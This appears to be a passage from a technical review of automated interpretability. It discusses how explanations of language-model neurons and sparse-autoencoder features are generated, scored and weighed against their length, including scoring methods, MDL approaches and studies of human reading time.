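For some features, the choice of examples matters far more than the medians suggest. One feature's strongest examples led to a 32-word explanation about buffers as physical barriers and in chemistry and data processing, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to a 29-word explanation that added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" and scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection. The feature probably responds to words that begin with "buff", but neither explanation includes this.

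Another feature fires on passages about food, often leftovers. The explanation based on its strongest examples scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given examples from the whole activation range, the explainer missed the food and wrote about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above the 0.51 that random explanations get.

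Paulo and colleagues say that the strongest examples often produce more concise explanations. But in both of these pairs, the explanation from the strongest examples is the longer one (38 words against 22 for the food feature), so an explanation can cover more without using more words.

Weak activations seem less useful than strong ones for explaining neurons. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* includes a test on GPT-2 XL neurons in which the explainer read excerpts from different parts of the activation range. Explanations based on the top quarter separated matching texts from control texts with an average AUC of 0.65, the same as explanations based on the top 1%. Those based on the lower three quarters averaged 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.54 for explanations of randomly grouped sentences.

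This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for features. A feature is inactive on most text, so even a weak activation is informative. But a neuron has some activation on every token, and most ordinary text falls in the lower three quarters of its range. The AUC also favours strong triggers, because texts written from a correct explanation of a weak trigger activate the neuron barely more than the controls do.

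More examples raise scores slightly, up to a point. In Paulo and colleagues' test, going from 10 to 40 examples raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and using 60 brought no further gain. When Puri and colleagues went from 5 to 50 examples, clarity (whether texts written from the explanation activate the unit) rose from 0.56 to 0.60 for features and from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons.

These experiments used only activating examples. Adding similar but non-activating examples to the prompt should make explanations more precise, as counterexamples did for Bills and colleagues, but it could lower recall if the explainer rules out too much.

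### What the explainer may write

The instructions differ in more than length.

| Prompt | Length | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | A single sentence | Name the main thing the neuron finds, and don't list words |
| Paulo and colleagues | "Short and concise" | Summarise the patterns, and don't list possible interpretations |
| Puri and colleagues | "Very few words" | Describe the highlighted tokens, and ignore the rest of the sentence unless it is essential |
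| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | Less than a full sentence | Find overarching concepts, and don't list or quote words from the texts |

Some of these rules exclude the best explanation for certain units. The PRISM prompt's ban on quoting words would rule out "words that begin with 'buff'", which is short and easy to check. An explainer under this rule has to find a concept that covers buffers, buffs and the television series Buffy, and will probably write something longer and less accurate.

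The instruction to ignore the rest of the sentence encourages a different error, leaving out necessary context. Puri and colleagues' "belt" explanation omitted the words "under someone's", a mistake that an explainer could easily make if it concentrates on highlighted tokens. The same prompt suits a feature that fires on one word in any context. One of its worked examples, "Presence of the word 'all'", is both short and exact.

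Paulo and colleagues' prompt first requires an interpretation that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns" and later requires brevity. The explainer can satisfy both by adding loose qualifications. A 29-word explanation in the paper describes proper and common nouns, "often denoting names, organizations, or entities, sometimes indicating presentations or resources". Its detection and fuzzing scores were 0.68 and 0.56. The phrases with "often" and "sometimes" exclude nothing, since a noun that has nothing to do with presentations still fits. They give the reader more to read without adding a prediction that a test could contradict.

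A prompt can also allow the explainer to give no explanation. Puri and colleagues instruct their explainer to return "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the examples have no coherent theme. Without this option, an explainer that finds no pattern is likely to write a vague phrase.

There is some evidence on how much prompts matter, most of it for features. Puri and colleagues' explanations averaged 0.57 on clarity, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia's, and 0.69 on purity, compared with 0.60. But they also processed the data differently and used the same measures to improve their prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt had a clearer effect, raising clarity from 0.53 with none to 0.60 with five and 0.61 with twenty. Giving the explainer numerical activations instead of brackets around the active tokens made little difference. Purity rose by 0.03 for both neurons and features, and clarity rose by 0.02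 for features only. Paulo and colleagues found that having the explainer reason step by step first didn't raise median scores.

### How a scorer can excuse a vague explanation

The scorer's prompt also affects how strictly the scorer applies an explanation. Paulo and colleagues include worked examples in their scorer's prompt. In one, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." In the correct answers for detection, a text about a tight end counts as a match, but so does one about tackles and a guard, which are other positions. In the fuzzing answers, marked mentions of running backs, tackles and a guard count as matches.

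A scorer that learns from these answers will probably treat the words after "specifically" as an example rather than a restriction. The detection answers are inconsistent, though, since they reject a text about a defensive end. Huang and colleagues had found explanations with the same ambiguous wording, which the prompt here resolves in favour of the broad reading.

To see the effect on length, suppose a feature fires only on texts about tight ends. A test has 100 such texts and 100 non-activating texts, 50 of which mention other football positions. The table gives the accuracy of two explanations with a strict scorer and with one that accepts any football position.

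| Explanation | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|
| football positions | 75% | 75% |
| football positions, specifically the tight end position | 100% | 75% |

With the lenient scorer, the restricting words don't raise the score, even though the test contains hard negatives. Selecting explanations by this score therefore doesn't favor keeping those words, or correcting them if they are wrong, because "specifically the quarterback position" would also score 75%.

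Telling the scorer not to read explanations too specifically would lead it to accept activating texts that only loosely fit the explanation. If the non-activating texts were random, a vague explanation would then score nearly as well as an exact one.

The problem affects claims about whole models as well as choices between explanations. *DLM-Scope* explains features of diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. Its interpretability score is a judge model's detection accuracy. A lenient judge can therefore make the features themselves look easier to interpret.

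Puri and colleagues instead use a rating prompt that asks for "conservative ratings" and instructs the model to choose the lower rating when in doubt. This penalises vague explanations, but it may also penalise short ones that a person would understand correctly, so it probably favours more explicit explanations.

Strictness is hard to control for texts that only partly match the concept. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o, the two models agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, but only 45% of those it rated as partial matches. Because purity and responsiveness leave out partial matches, changing the rating model can change which texts these measures include.

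### Why a search can stop before the rare trigger

Even with good examples and a strict scorer, a stopping rule can leave an explanation incomplete. A hypothetical feature fires on recipe quantities in 95% of its activating texts and on chess moves in the other 5%. The test has 95 texts with recipe quantities, 5 with chess moves, and 100 random texts that don't activate the feature.

If the scorer makes no mistakes, the explanation "quantities in recipes" sorts 195 of the 200 texts correctly, an accuracy of 97.5%. A search that stops at 90% ends with this explanation. Adding "or chess moves" would raise the accuracy to 100%, but this search would already have stopped. A search with a tolerance of three points would test the addition and reject it, because the gain is only 2.5 points.

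In a balanced test like this one, omitting a trigger that accounts for a share s of the activating texts lowers accuracy by s/2. A search that stops at accuracy a can therefore omit triggers with a total share of up to

s = 2(1 − a)

That is 20% of the activating texts if the search stops at 90% accuracy, 10% at 95% and 2% at 99%. However, the median detection accuracy in Paulo and colleagues' experiment was about 74%, so most searches would never reach 99% and would keep adding clauses until the budget ran out.

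The examples shown to the explainer may also include no chess moves. A random sample of 40 activating texts has a 13% chance of containing none. If chess moves activate the feature more weakly than recipes do, the 40 strongest examples will contain none.

If a pipeline uses only generation scoring, the short explanation gets a perfect score, so raising the pass mark cannot reveal the missing trigger. DAFI adds texts that fall just outside the explanation, but a language model asked for near misses to recipe quantities is unlikely to write about chess.

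The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number. All five texts that the short explanation misses contain chess moves, while five random mistakes by a scorer would probably have little in common. A pipeline could give the missed texts to the explainer and stop only when the explainer finds no shared pattern in them. This would let the pipeline keep a rare trigger in the explanation without revising the explanation to fit every scoring mistake.

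### Five explanations instead of one

PRISM always writes five explanations, one for each cluster of strongly activating excerpts, so it needs no rule for when to stop. A rare trigger can get its own cluster if it activates the unit strongly enough. The table compares these explanations with single ones, using the AUC for distinguishing between control texts and texts written from an explanation. The single explanations for GPT-2 XL come from Bills and colleagues. The other single explanations come from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), whose explainer also uses data on a unit's effect on the model's output.

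| Model | Units | Best of five | Average of five | Single explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small | Features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 | Features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five explanations clearly outscores the single explanation only for neurons, and PRISM's test with explanations from other neurons showed that part of that lead is luck. The averages are a fairer comparison, and none is clearly higher than a single explanation's score.

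For GPT-2 XL this is still a fairly good result. If five explanations name different triggers and each works about as well as the single one, a reader learns more from the five together. But the AUC scores each explanation separately, so it can't confirm this. A direct test would measure what share of a neuron's activating texts the five explanations cover together, and compare it with the single explanation's share.

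The low scores for features call for caution. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* prints a formula for the AUC that gives no credit for ties, although ties usually count as half. A sparse feature is often exactly zero on both the matching text and the control text, and these ties pull the score below 0.5 even if the explanation itself does not lower it. The paper concludes that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than features, but this formula may account for some of the difference. Each row also covers only about 60 units.

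Five explanations can be too many for a neuron. For one neuron that responds to units of time, time units appeared in the explanations for almost every cluster, so the explanations repeated nearly the same phrase. PRISM measures this repetition as the average similarity between the five explanations. Low similarity suggests that the neuron has several meanings, but it can also result from five poor explanations. The explanations for Llama's neurons were often about as dissimilar as randomly chosen ones, and their average AUC was 0.52, so they seem to contain a lot of noise.

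An explanation's wording also depends on who writes it. One of the paper's authors labelled the clusters of six units by hand, without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels were wordier and tended to describe the context of the highlighted words, while the author's often just named the concept. The comparison is too small to show which style predicts activations better.

### Good features with bad explanations

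Puri and colleagues use their measures to distinguish problems that need different fixes. The "belt" explanation needed a few more words. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, and its explanation scored low on both clarity and purity. A more complete explanation of that feature would be a long list with no theme. A third explanation correctly names its feature's main concept but has low purity because the feature has other triggers, so adding clauses could help. A fourth is too broad and needs a narrower concept, which may not take more words.

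Autoencoder features can be harder to describe than neurons because they are more specific. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, features had higher purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Many features had explanations that were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce texts that activated the features. A neuron with several triggers has an advantage on clarity because an explanation can score well by covering just one of them.

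Making the autoencoder larger made the problem worse.

| Explanations | Number of features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues' | 16,384 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues' | 65,536 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia's | 16,384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia's | 65,536 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity fell most with both sets of explanations. Puri and colleagues suspect that a larger autoencoder divides concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder for the explainer to put into words. If so, asking for "very few words" hurts explanations more as autoencoders grow, because describing a narrower feature often takes an extra condition.

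Some of the low clarity may come from the test. The prompt for writing test texts encourages creativity and allows a text to leave the concept unstated. That suits a feature for irony, but if a feature fires on one particular word, a text that only alludes to that word won't activate the feature, and a correct explanation gets a low score. Telling the model to use the exact word would fix this better than lengthening the explanation.

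### Describing what a feature does to the output

The explanations so far describe only what activates a unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe how the unit affects the model's output. One of their features activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war. Identifying its role in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" requires both descriptions.

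They tested two ways of obtaining the output half. In the first, vocabulary projection, they multiply the feature's direction v by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its internal state into token scores:

w = U × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The highest values in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. The explainer reads 50 tokens from each end and writes a description. The second method, token change, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which token scores change most. Both methods require much less computation than searching a large collection of texts for activating examples.

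The researchers test each explanation in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the explanation passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model writes, and do the same with two random units. A judge model then has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the explanation, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

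Explanations based on activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by margins of up to 15% to 30%. The pattern held for 9,600 features in three models and for 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A pipeline that scores explanations only with inputs will therefore tend to select those that describe what activates a unit, and it may discard a correct description of how the unit affects the output.

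Combining both kinds of data improved both scores. For Gemma 2 features, the combined explanations did 6% to 10% better than the next best single method. The main exception was the input test on neurons, where Choi and colleagues' best-of-k explanations scored slightly higher. This is expected, because their pipeline selects the explanations that best predict activations.

The gain may come partly from the explanation's added length, not only from information about outputs. An explanation passes the input test if it leads to higher activations on average, so an extra guess that happens to include the right word can help. A useful comparison would be to join two explanations that both come from activating texts, which would add words without adding output data.

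When combining data, giving the explainer all the raw data at once usually worked better on the input test, while joining finished descriptions worked best on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed explanations help a model write activating sentences, and that concise ones are easier to match to outputs. But joining several descriptions would normally produce the longer text, so their reasoning seems to imply the opposite of what they found.

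For many features, the second half adds little. The researchers read both kinds of description for 100 Gemma 2 features, using only descriptions that passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the two descriptions had much the same meaning. In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. Always joining the two would lengthen about 40% of explanations for almost no benefit, and comparing them first would avoid most of that added length.

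## How should length be weighed against score?

Joining a feature's two descriptions makes every explanation longer but improves only some, so a pipeline needs a rule for when to keep the extra words. Any such rule has to weigh score against length, which have no common unit.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is to set a maximum length and keep the highest-scoring explanation within it. This assumes that every neuron deserves about the same amount of a reader's attention, however complicated it is. Computing time used to be another reason for a low limit, but it matters less now. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* reports that, on a dataset of moderate complexity, an older guided beam search took 0.62 minutes per neuron for formulas of three concepts and 25 minutes for formulas of twenty. On the same dataset, the paper's own beam search took between 0.19 and 0.42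 minutes at every length.

Some prompts call for brevity without setting a length limit. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing the parts of a language model that contribute to an output, prompts its explainer to use "as few words as possible". This leaves the trade-off between brevity and accuracy to the explainer.

A pipeline can instead set a target score and keep the shortest explanation that reaches it. This assumes that a given score means the same thing for every neuron and that some explanation can reach the target. It also favours short explanations that reach the target by chance. An explanation with a true accuracy of 85% will score at least 90% on 100 random texts about one time in ten, and the pipeline will then keep it over a longer one whose true accuracy is at least 90%.

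A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each word, so the pipeline maximises

score − λ × length

where λ is the number of points that a word has to earn. This rule lets complicated neurons have longer explanations, but it assumes that the fortieth word costs the reader exactly as much as the fourth.

The last option is to report the best score at every length and let the reader choose. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does something similar for the behaviour of whole vision models, grouping explanations by their number of concepts and plotting how much each one covers. Readers need time to choose a length for each neuron, which is realistic for a dozen neurons but not for a whole model.

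The invented feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows how the rules differ. Its 200 test texts include one non-activating text with "stop" in the easy version and 50 in the hard version. The candidate explanations are "the word 'stop'" (three words), "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" (five) and "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" (seven).

| Rule | Choice in the easy test | Choice in the hard test |
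|---|---|---|
| At most five words | Three words, 99.5% | Five words, 80% |
| Shortest with at least 90% | Three words, 99.5% | Seven words, 100% |
| Penalty of one point per word | Three words, 99.5% | Seven words, 100% |
| Report every length | 99.5% at three words, 100% at seven | 75% at three words, 80% at five, 100% at seven |

In the hard test, the explanation produced under the budget misses every "won't stop", although two more words would have made it perfect. Someone who saw the scores at every length would notice this immediately.

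### λ is a price

The penalty gives each explanation a single number, but that number depends on λ, which the user has to supply, so the penalty is less objective than it looks next to the other rules. In the hard test, the four extra words of the full explanation raise accuracy by 25 points, or 6.25 points per word. In the easy test, they raise it by 0.125 points per word. With λ set at 1, the user gets the long explanation in the hard test and the short one in the easy test. With λ set at 0.1, the user gets the long one in both.

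Measured data can't determine the right penalty per word, λ, either, because that depends on who will read the explanations and why. In Zhang and Wang's experiment with budgets of 15, 30 and 60 words, accuracy rose by about 0.26 points per additional word from 15 to 30 words and by 0.20 from 30 to 60. The 15-word budget is therefore best if λ is above 0.26, and the 60-word budget is best if λ is below 0.20.

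A value of λ chosen for one score also can't be reused for another. The tolerance of 0.02 per concept in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* is measured in correlation, and the penalty per token in the experiment with natural language autoencoders is measured in units of their training reward. Neither implies how much a longer explanation must improve detection accuracy to justify its length.

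Applying the length penalty at each step, as a tolerance does, can give a different answer from applying it to finished explanations. Suppose λ is three points per word in the hard test. The full explanation then has the best penalised score, 79, against 66 for the three-word one. But suppose a search starts from "the word 'stop'" and first tries adding "after 'don't'". Those two words raise the score by five points and the penalty by six, so the search rejects them and never reaches the full explanation.

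### Counting bits

Minimum description length (MDL) is an attempt to derive the price instead of asking the user for it. It measures both the explanation and its errors in bits, so they can simply be added. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write the quantity to minimise as

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H, and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data D once H is known.

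Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 200 test texts, but only the sender knows which ones activate a feature. The sender transmits an explanation, the receiver uses it to predict which texts activate the feature, and the sender then lists the texts where the prediction was wrong. The best explanation minimizes the combined length of the explanation and the list.

Suppose each word takes 10 bits, enough to pick one word from a list of 1,024. If an explanation is wrong about k of the 200 texts, the sender has to identify those k texts. There are C(200, k) possible sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the correction takes log₂ C(200, k) bits. (The sender also has to state k, but that can take the same number of bits for every explanation.) The table assumes a scorer that applies each explanation perfectly.

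| Explanation | Bits for words | Bits for errors, easy test | Total | Bits for errors, hard test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 196 | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| the word "stop" | 30 | 8 | 38 | 158 | 188 |
| the word "stop" after "don't" | 50 | 141 | 191 | 141 | 191 |
| the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The full explanation has four more words than "the word 'stop'", and those words add 40 bits. In the easy test they correct one error and save about 8 bits, so the short explanation is better. In the hard test they correct 50 errors and save about 158 bits, so the full explanation is better. The comparison needed no λ, and both choices seem sensible for the texts being tested.

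### Where the user's choices come back in

The answer depends on how many texts the test contains. If the easy test grew to 1,000 texts in the same proportions, the short explanation would make five errors, which would take 43 bits to correct, and the full explanation would give a slightly shorter message overall. If the hard test shrank to 20 texts, the shortest message would contain no explanation. It would just list the ten activating texts, which would take about 17 bits, compared with 44 for the short explanation with its corrections and 70 for the full one.

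The accuracy gain MDL requires for extra words depends on the number of texts in the test. With 200 texts, MDL favors adding four words if there are at least seven errors and the words correct them all, a gain of at least 3.5 points. With 2,000 texts, five errors are enough, a gain of 0.25 points. As the test grows, almost any true clause eventually meets the requirement, so MDL doesn't prevent explanations that are accurate but too long to read.

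When the scorer makes many mistakes, an added clause must correct even more of them to justify its length. Suppose that the scorer gets 40 of the 200 texts wrong with the short explanation. One more or one fewer error then changes the message length by only about two bits, and a four-word clause has to correct 17 errors to save as many bits as it adds.

The code for words matters just as much. With a perfect scorer, the four-word clause needs to correct seven errors at 10 bits per word, three at five bits, and 13 at the 15.6 bits needed to pick each word from a list of 50,000. A code based on a language model would use few bits for predictable words such as "or" and more for rare ones, so among explanations of the same length it would favour those with ordinary phrases over those with unusual words.

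The number of bits needed to send an explanation doesn't have to depend on its length. If a pipeline generates 25 drafts and the receiver has the same list, the sender needs to send only the number of the winning draft, which takes 4.6 bits whether the draft has three words or thirty. This code is legitimate, but it doesn't help keep explanations readable.

Abudy and colleagues show how a code reflects a judgement about simplicity. They trained small networks and penalized each weight according to how long it is when written as a fraction. In their code, 0.1 is simple because it equals 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 is complex because it equals 1117/50,000. They wanted the code to match people's intuitions, which a plain binary code would not have done.

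Their experiments show that counting bits can beat simpler penalties. Each experiment began with a network that perfectly solved a task such as matching brackets, and an evolutionary search then modified it. For the task with one kind of bracket, the MDL search kept a network of 113 bits and stayed within 0.1% of the best possible test loss. Searches with the two usual penalties on weight size ended with networks of 753 and 1,140 bits, whose test losses were 7.5% and 10.7% above the optimum. The networks were learning formal languages, so the result is encouraging for explanations of neurons but doesn't test whether counting bits works for them.

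### Pricing a decomposition instead of a label

Interpretability researchers have already used MDL, but mostly to decide how to divide a model into parts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a model's internal activations to a friend. The friend receives the values of the active features and a decoder that turns them back into activations. For a given token, the message needs at most about

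L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each value and D is the total number of features. With more features to choose from, fewer need to be active, but naming each one takes more bits.

For one autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 features active and seven bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this case, but the formula gives about 2,006, apparently because the paper's calculation multiplied the two terms in brackets instead of adding them. Even with the corrected figure, the ordinary autoencoder has the shortest message, though it only approximates the activations, while the alternatives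 reproduce them exactly.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The one that gave the shortest description learned features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders learned nearly whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

Minimizing description length can favor a different autoencoder than minimizing the number of active features. Suppose two independent concepts each appear 10% of the time. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each, or three features: the first concept alone, the second alone, and both together. The three-feature version has slightly fewer active features on average (0.19 against 0.20), but under the paper's formula its description is longer (0.954 bits against 0.938). The extra feature shortens the description only if the concepts occur together often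 enough.

The paper treats the feature values themselves as the explanation, and notes in a footnote that putting them into natural language is a further step, so none of this determines how long a feature's label should be. But the paper does require that people can understand each feature separately, which means the lengths of the labels add up. With 65 active features, a reader would have about 1,500 words to read for a single token if each label were 23 words long, and 650 if each were ten.

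Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply MDL to explanations of a whole model. They split the total description length into complexity, which is the length of the explanation, and faithfulness, which is measured by the length of the corrections needed to match the model's behaviour. They then look for the least complex explanation whose faithfulness stays above a threshold chosen by the user, which is the target-score rule, rather than minimising the sum. Their justification is that researchers have a complete description of the model, so there is no noise in the data to balance against. A pipeline for neurons also has the exact activations, but it measures faithfulness through a scorer on a sample of texts, so noise remains.

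The paper also accepts that complexity depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and ability to reason. To avoid asking readers, it calculates an upper limit from the complexity of describing the model's parts and the complexity of relating those parts to human concepts. Dividing a model into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it reduces the first by more than it increases the second. The paper concentrates on reducing the first and leaves it to later work to describe the parts, which includes labelling neurons, and to check the descriptions.

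### When a useful clause looks useless at first

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a similar sum for mathematical explanations of neural networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines total surprise as the surprise of the explanation, which grows with its number of free choices, plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is given. ARC's example is to explain why a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

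| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With the last observation, the two halves are exact opposites, so one of them is always TRUE. But this explanation depends on the observation about NOT gates, which saved only 0.08 bits when it was added. A search with almost any tolerance would have rejected that observation and stopped at 107.25.

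The "stop" feature has the same problem in the hard test. Adding "after 'don't'" to the short explanation raises the total from 188 to 191 bits, but then adding "or 'won't'" lowers it to 70. A pipeline that compares total bits but tries only one new condition at a time would keep "the word 'stop'". To find the full explanation, it has to test revisions that add several conditions at once.

ARC's approach also accepts a lookup table as an explanation if nothing else has a lower total, for example when a network has only memorised facts. A lookup table is reasonable as a mathematical explanation for a computer to use, but not as a label for a person to read.

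Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, reach a similar formula from the philosophy of science. They call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. At a local maximum, no small edit improves the balance between the two. To check this, a pipeline would have to try deleting clauses as well as adding them. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the best one. In the hard test of the "stop" example, the short explanation passes the check if each edit can only add or remove one condition, but a better explanation is two edits away.

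Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to, conciseness is the number of bits needed to state it, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Parsimony is also often ambiguous, since "negative contractions" could count as one thing or a dozen. They say the right measure for interpretability is still an open question, and they recommend comparing explanations by accuracy and simplicity together, as the rule of reporting every length does.

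### What length costs readers

Another way to decide how heavily to penalize length is to measure how much extra length slows people down or causes mistakes. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) did this with lists of if-then rules, written by hand to look like the output of a machine-learning system. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in circumstances would alter the result.

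The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept those who passed the practice questions, which left 59 and 69 people in the two experiments on length. The lists had two, five or ten lines. The figures are average changes in response time, in seconds, for correct answers, and those for new concepts come from separate experiments.

| Addition | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
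| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept to learn | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The paper's text reports statistically significant effects of lines and terms only for meals, but its table shows much stronger evidence for medicines, so the text probably swaps the two. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so harder questions took longer instead of producing more errors. An earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), did find that accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer.

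A new concept therefore slowed participants about as much as five or six more lines. Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when the rules named it and referred back to the name. If the same is true of neuron explanations, replacing a few plain words with a technical term could make an explanation slower to read, and a penalty based on word count would reward the change because the explanation is shorter.

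Response times would at least give λ a meaningful unit. If an extra clause takes one second to read, adding one to every label takes about four and a half more hours for someone who reads the labels of all 16,384 features in an autoencoder, but the extra second is negligible for someone who is about to change a single feature and needs to know exactly what it does. The same pipeline could reasonably use a larger λ for the labels people browse and a smaller one for the description they open when they want details.

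The level of detail also affects trust and understanding. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much, while short or missing explanations had the opposite effects. Other research they cite found that complete explanations helped people accurately understand how a recommendation system worked. A length penalty based only on reading time would leave out both effects.

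All these studies used rules or decision systems. Lee and colleagues collected human ratings of neuron explanations, which are more relevant to this question. They compared OpenAI's original explainer prompt with four simpler ones on neurons in GPT-2 XL. Five of the paper's authors each rated explanations of 48 neurons, one per layer, from 1 to 5 and picked the best. They did not know which prompt had produced each explanation. The neurons all had simulation scores above 0.35, so they were easier to explain than most.

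With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the best new prompt averaged 4.31 and the original averaged 3.49. With GPT-4, all five prompts averaged between 4.27 and 4.40, and the differences were not statistically significant. The preferred prompt was 959 tokens long and the original was 2,338, but these are the lengths of the explainer's input. The paper doesn't report how long the explanations were, so we can't tell from its results whether the raters preferred short ones.

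The explanations varied in length. For one neuron, the five candidates ranged from six words, "words related to retail and stores", to a 13-word version that added "retail", "retailers" and "shops" as examples. A researcher could use the lengths and individual ratings to check whether people valued such additions. But the raters judged how well each explanation matched the neuron's activations, and the study didn't measure how long they took to understand it. Measuring how length affects readers' understanding would require an experiment that gives people short and long explanations of the same neuron, asks them to predict which new texts activate it, and records their accuracy and time.
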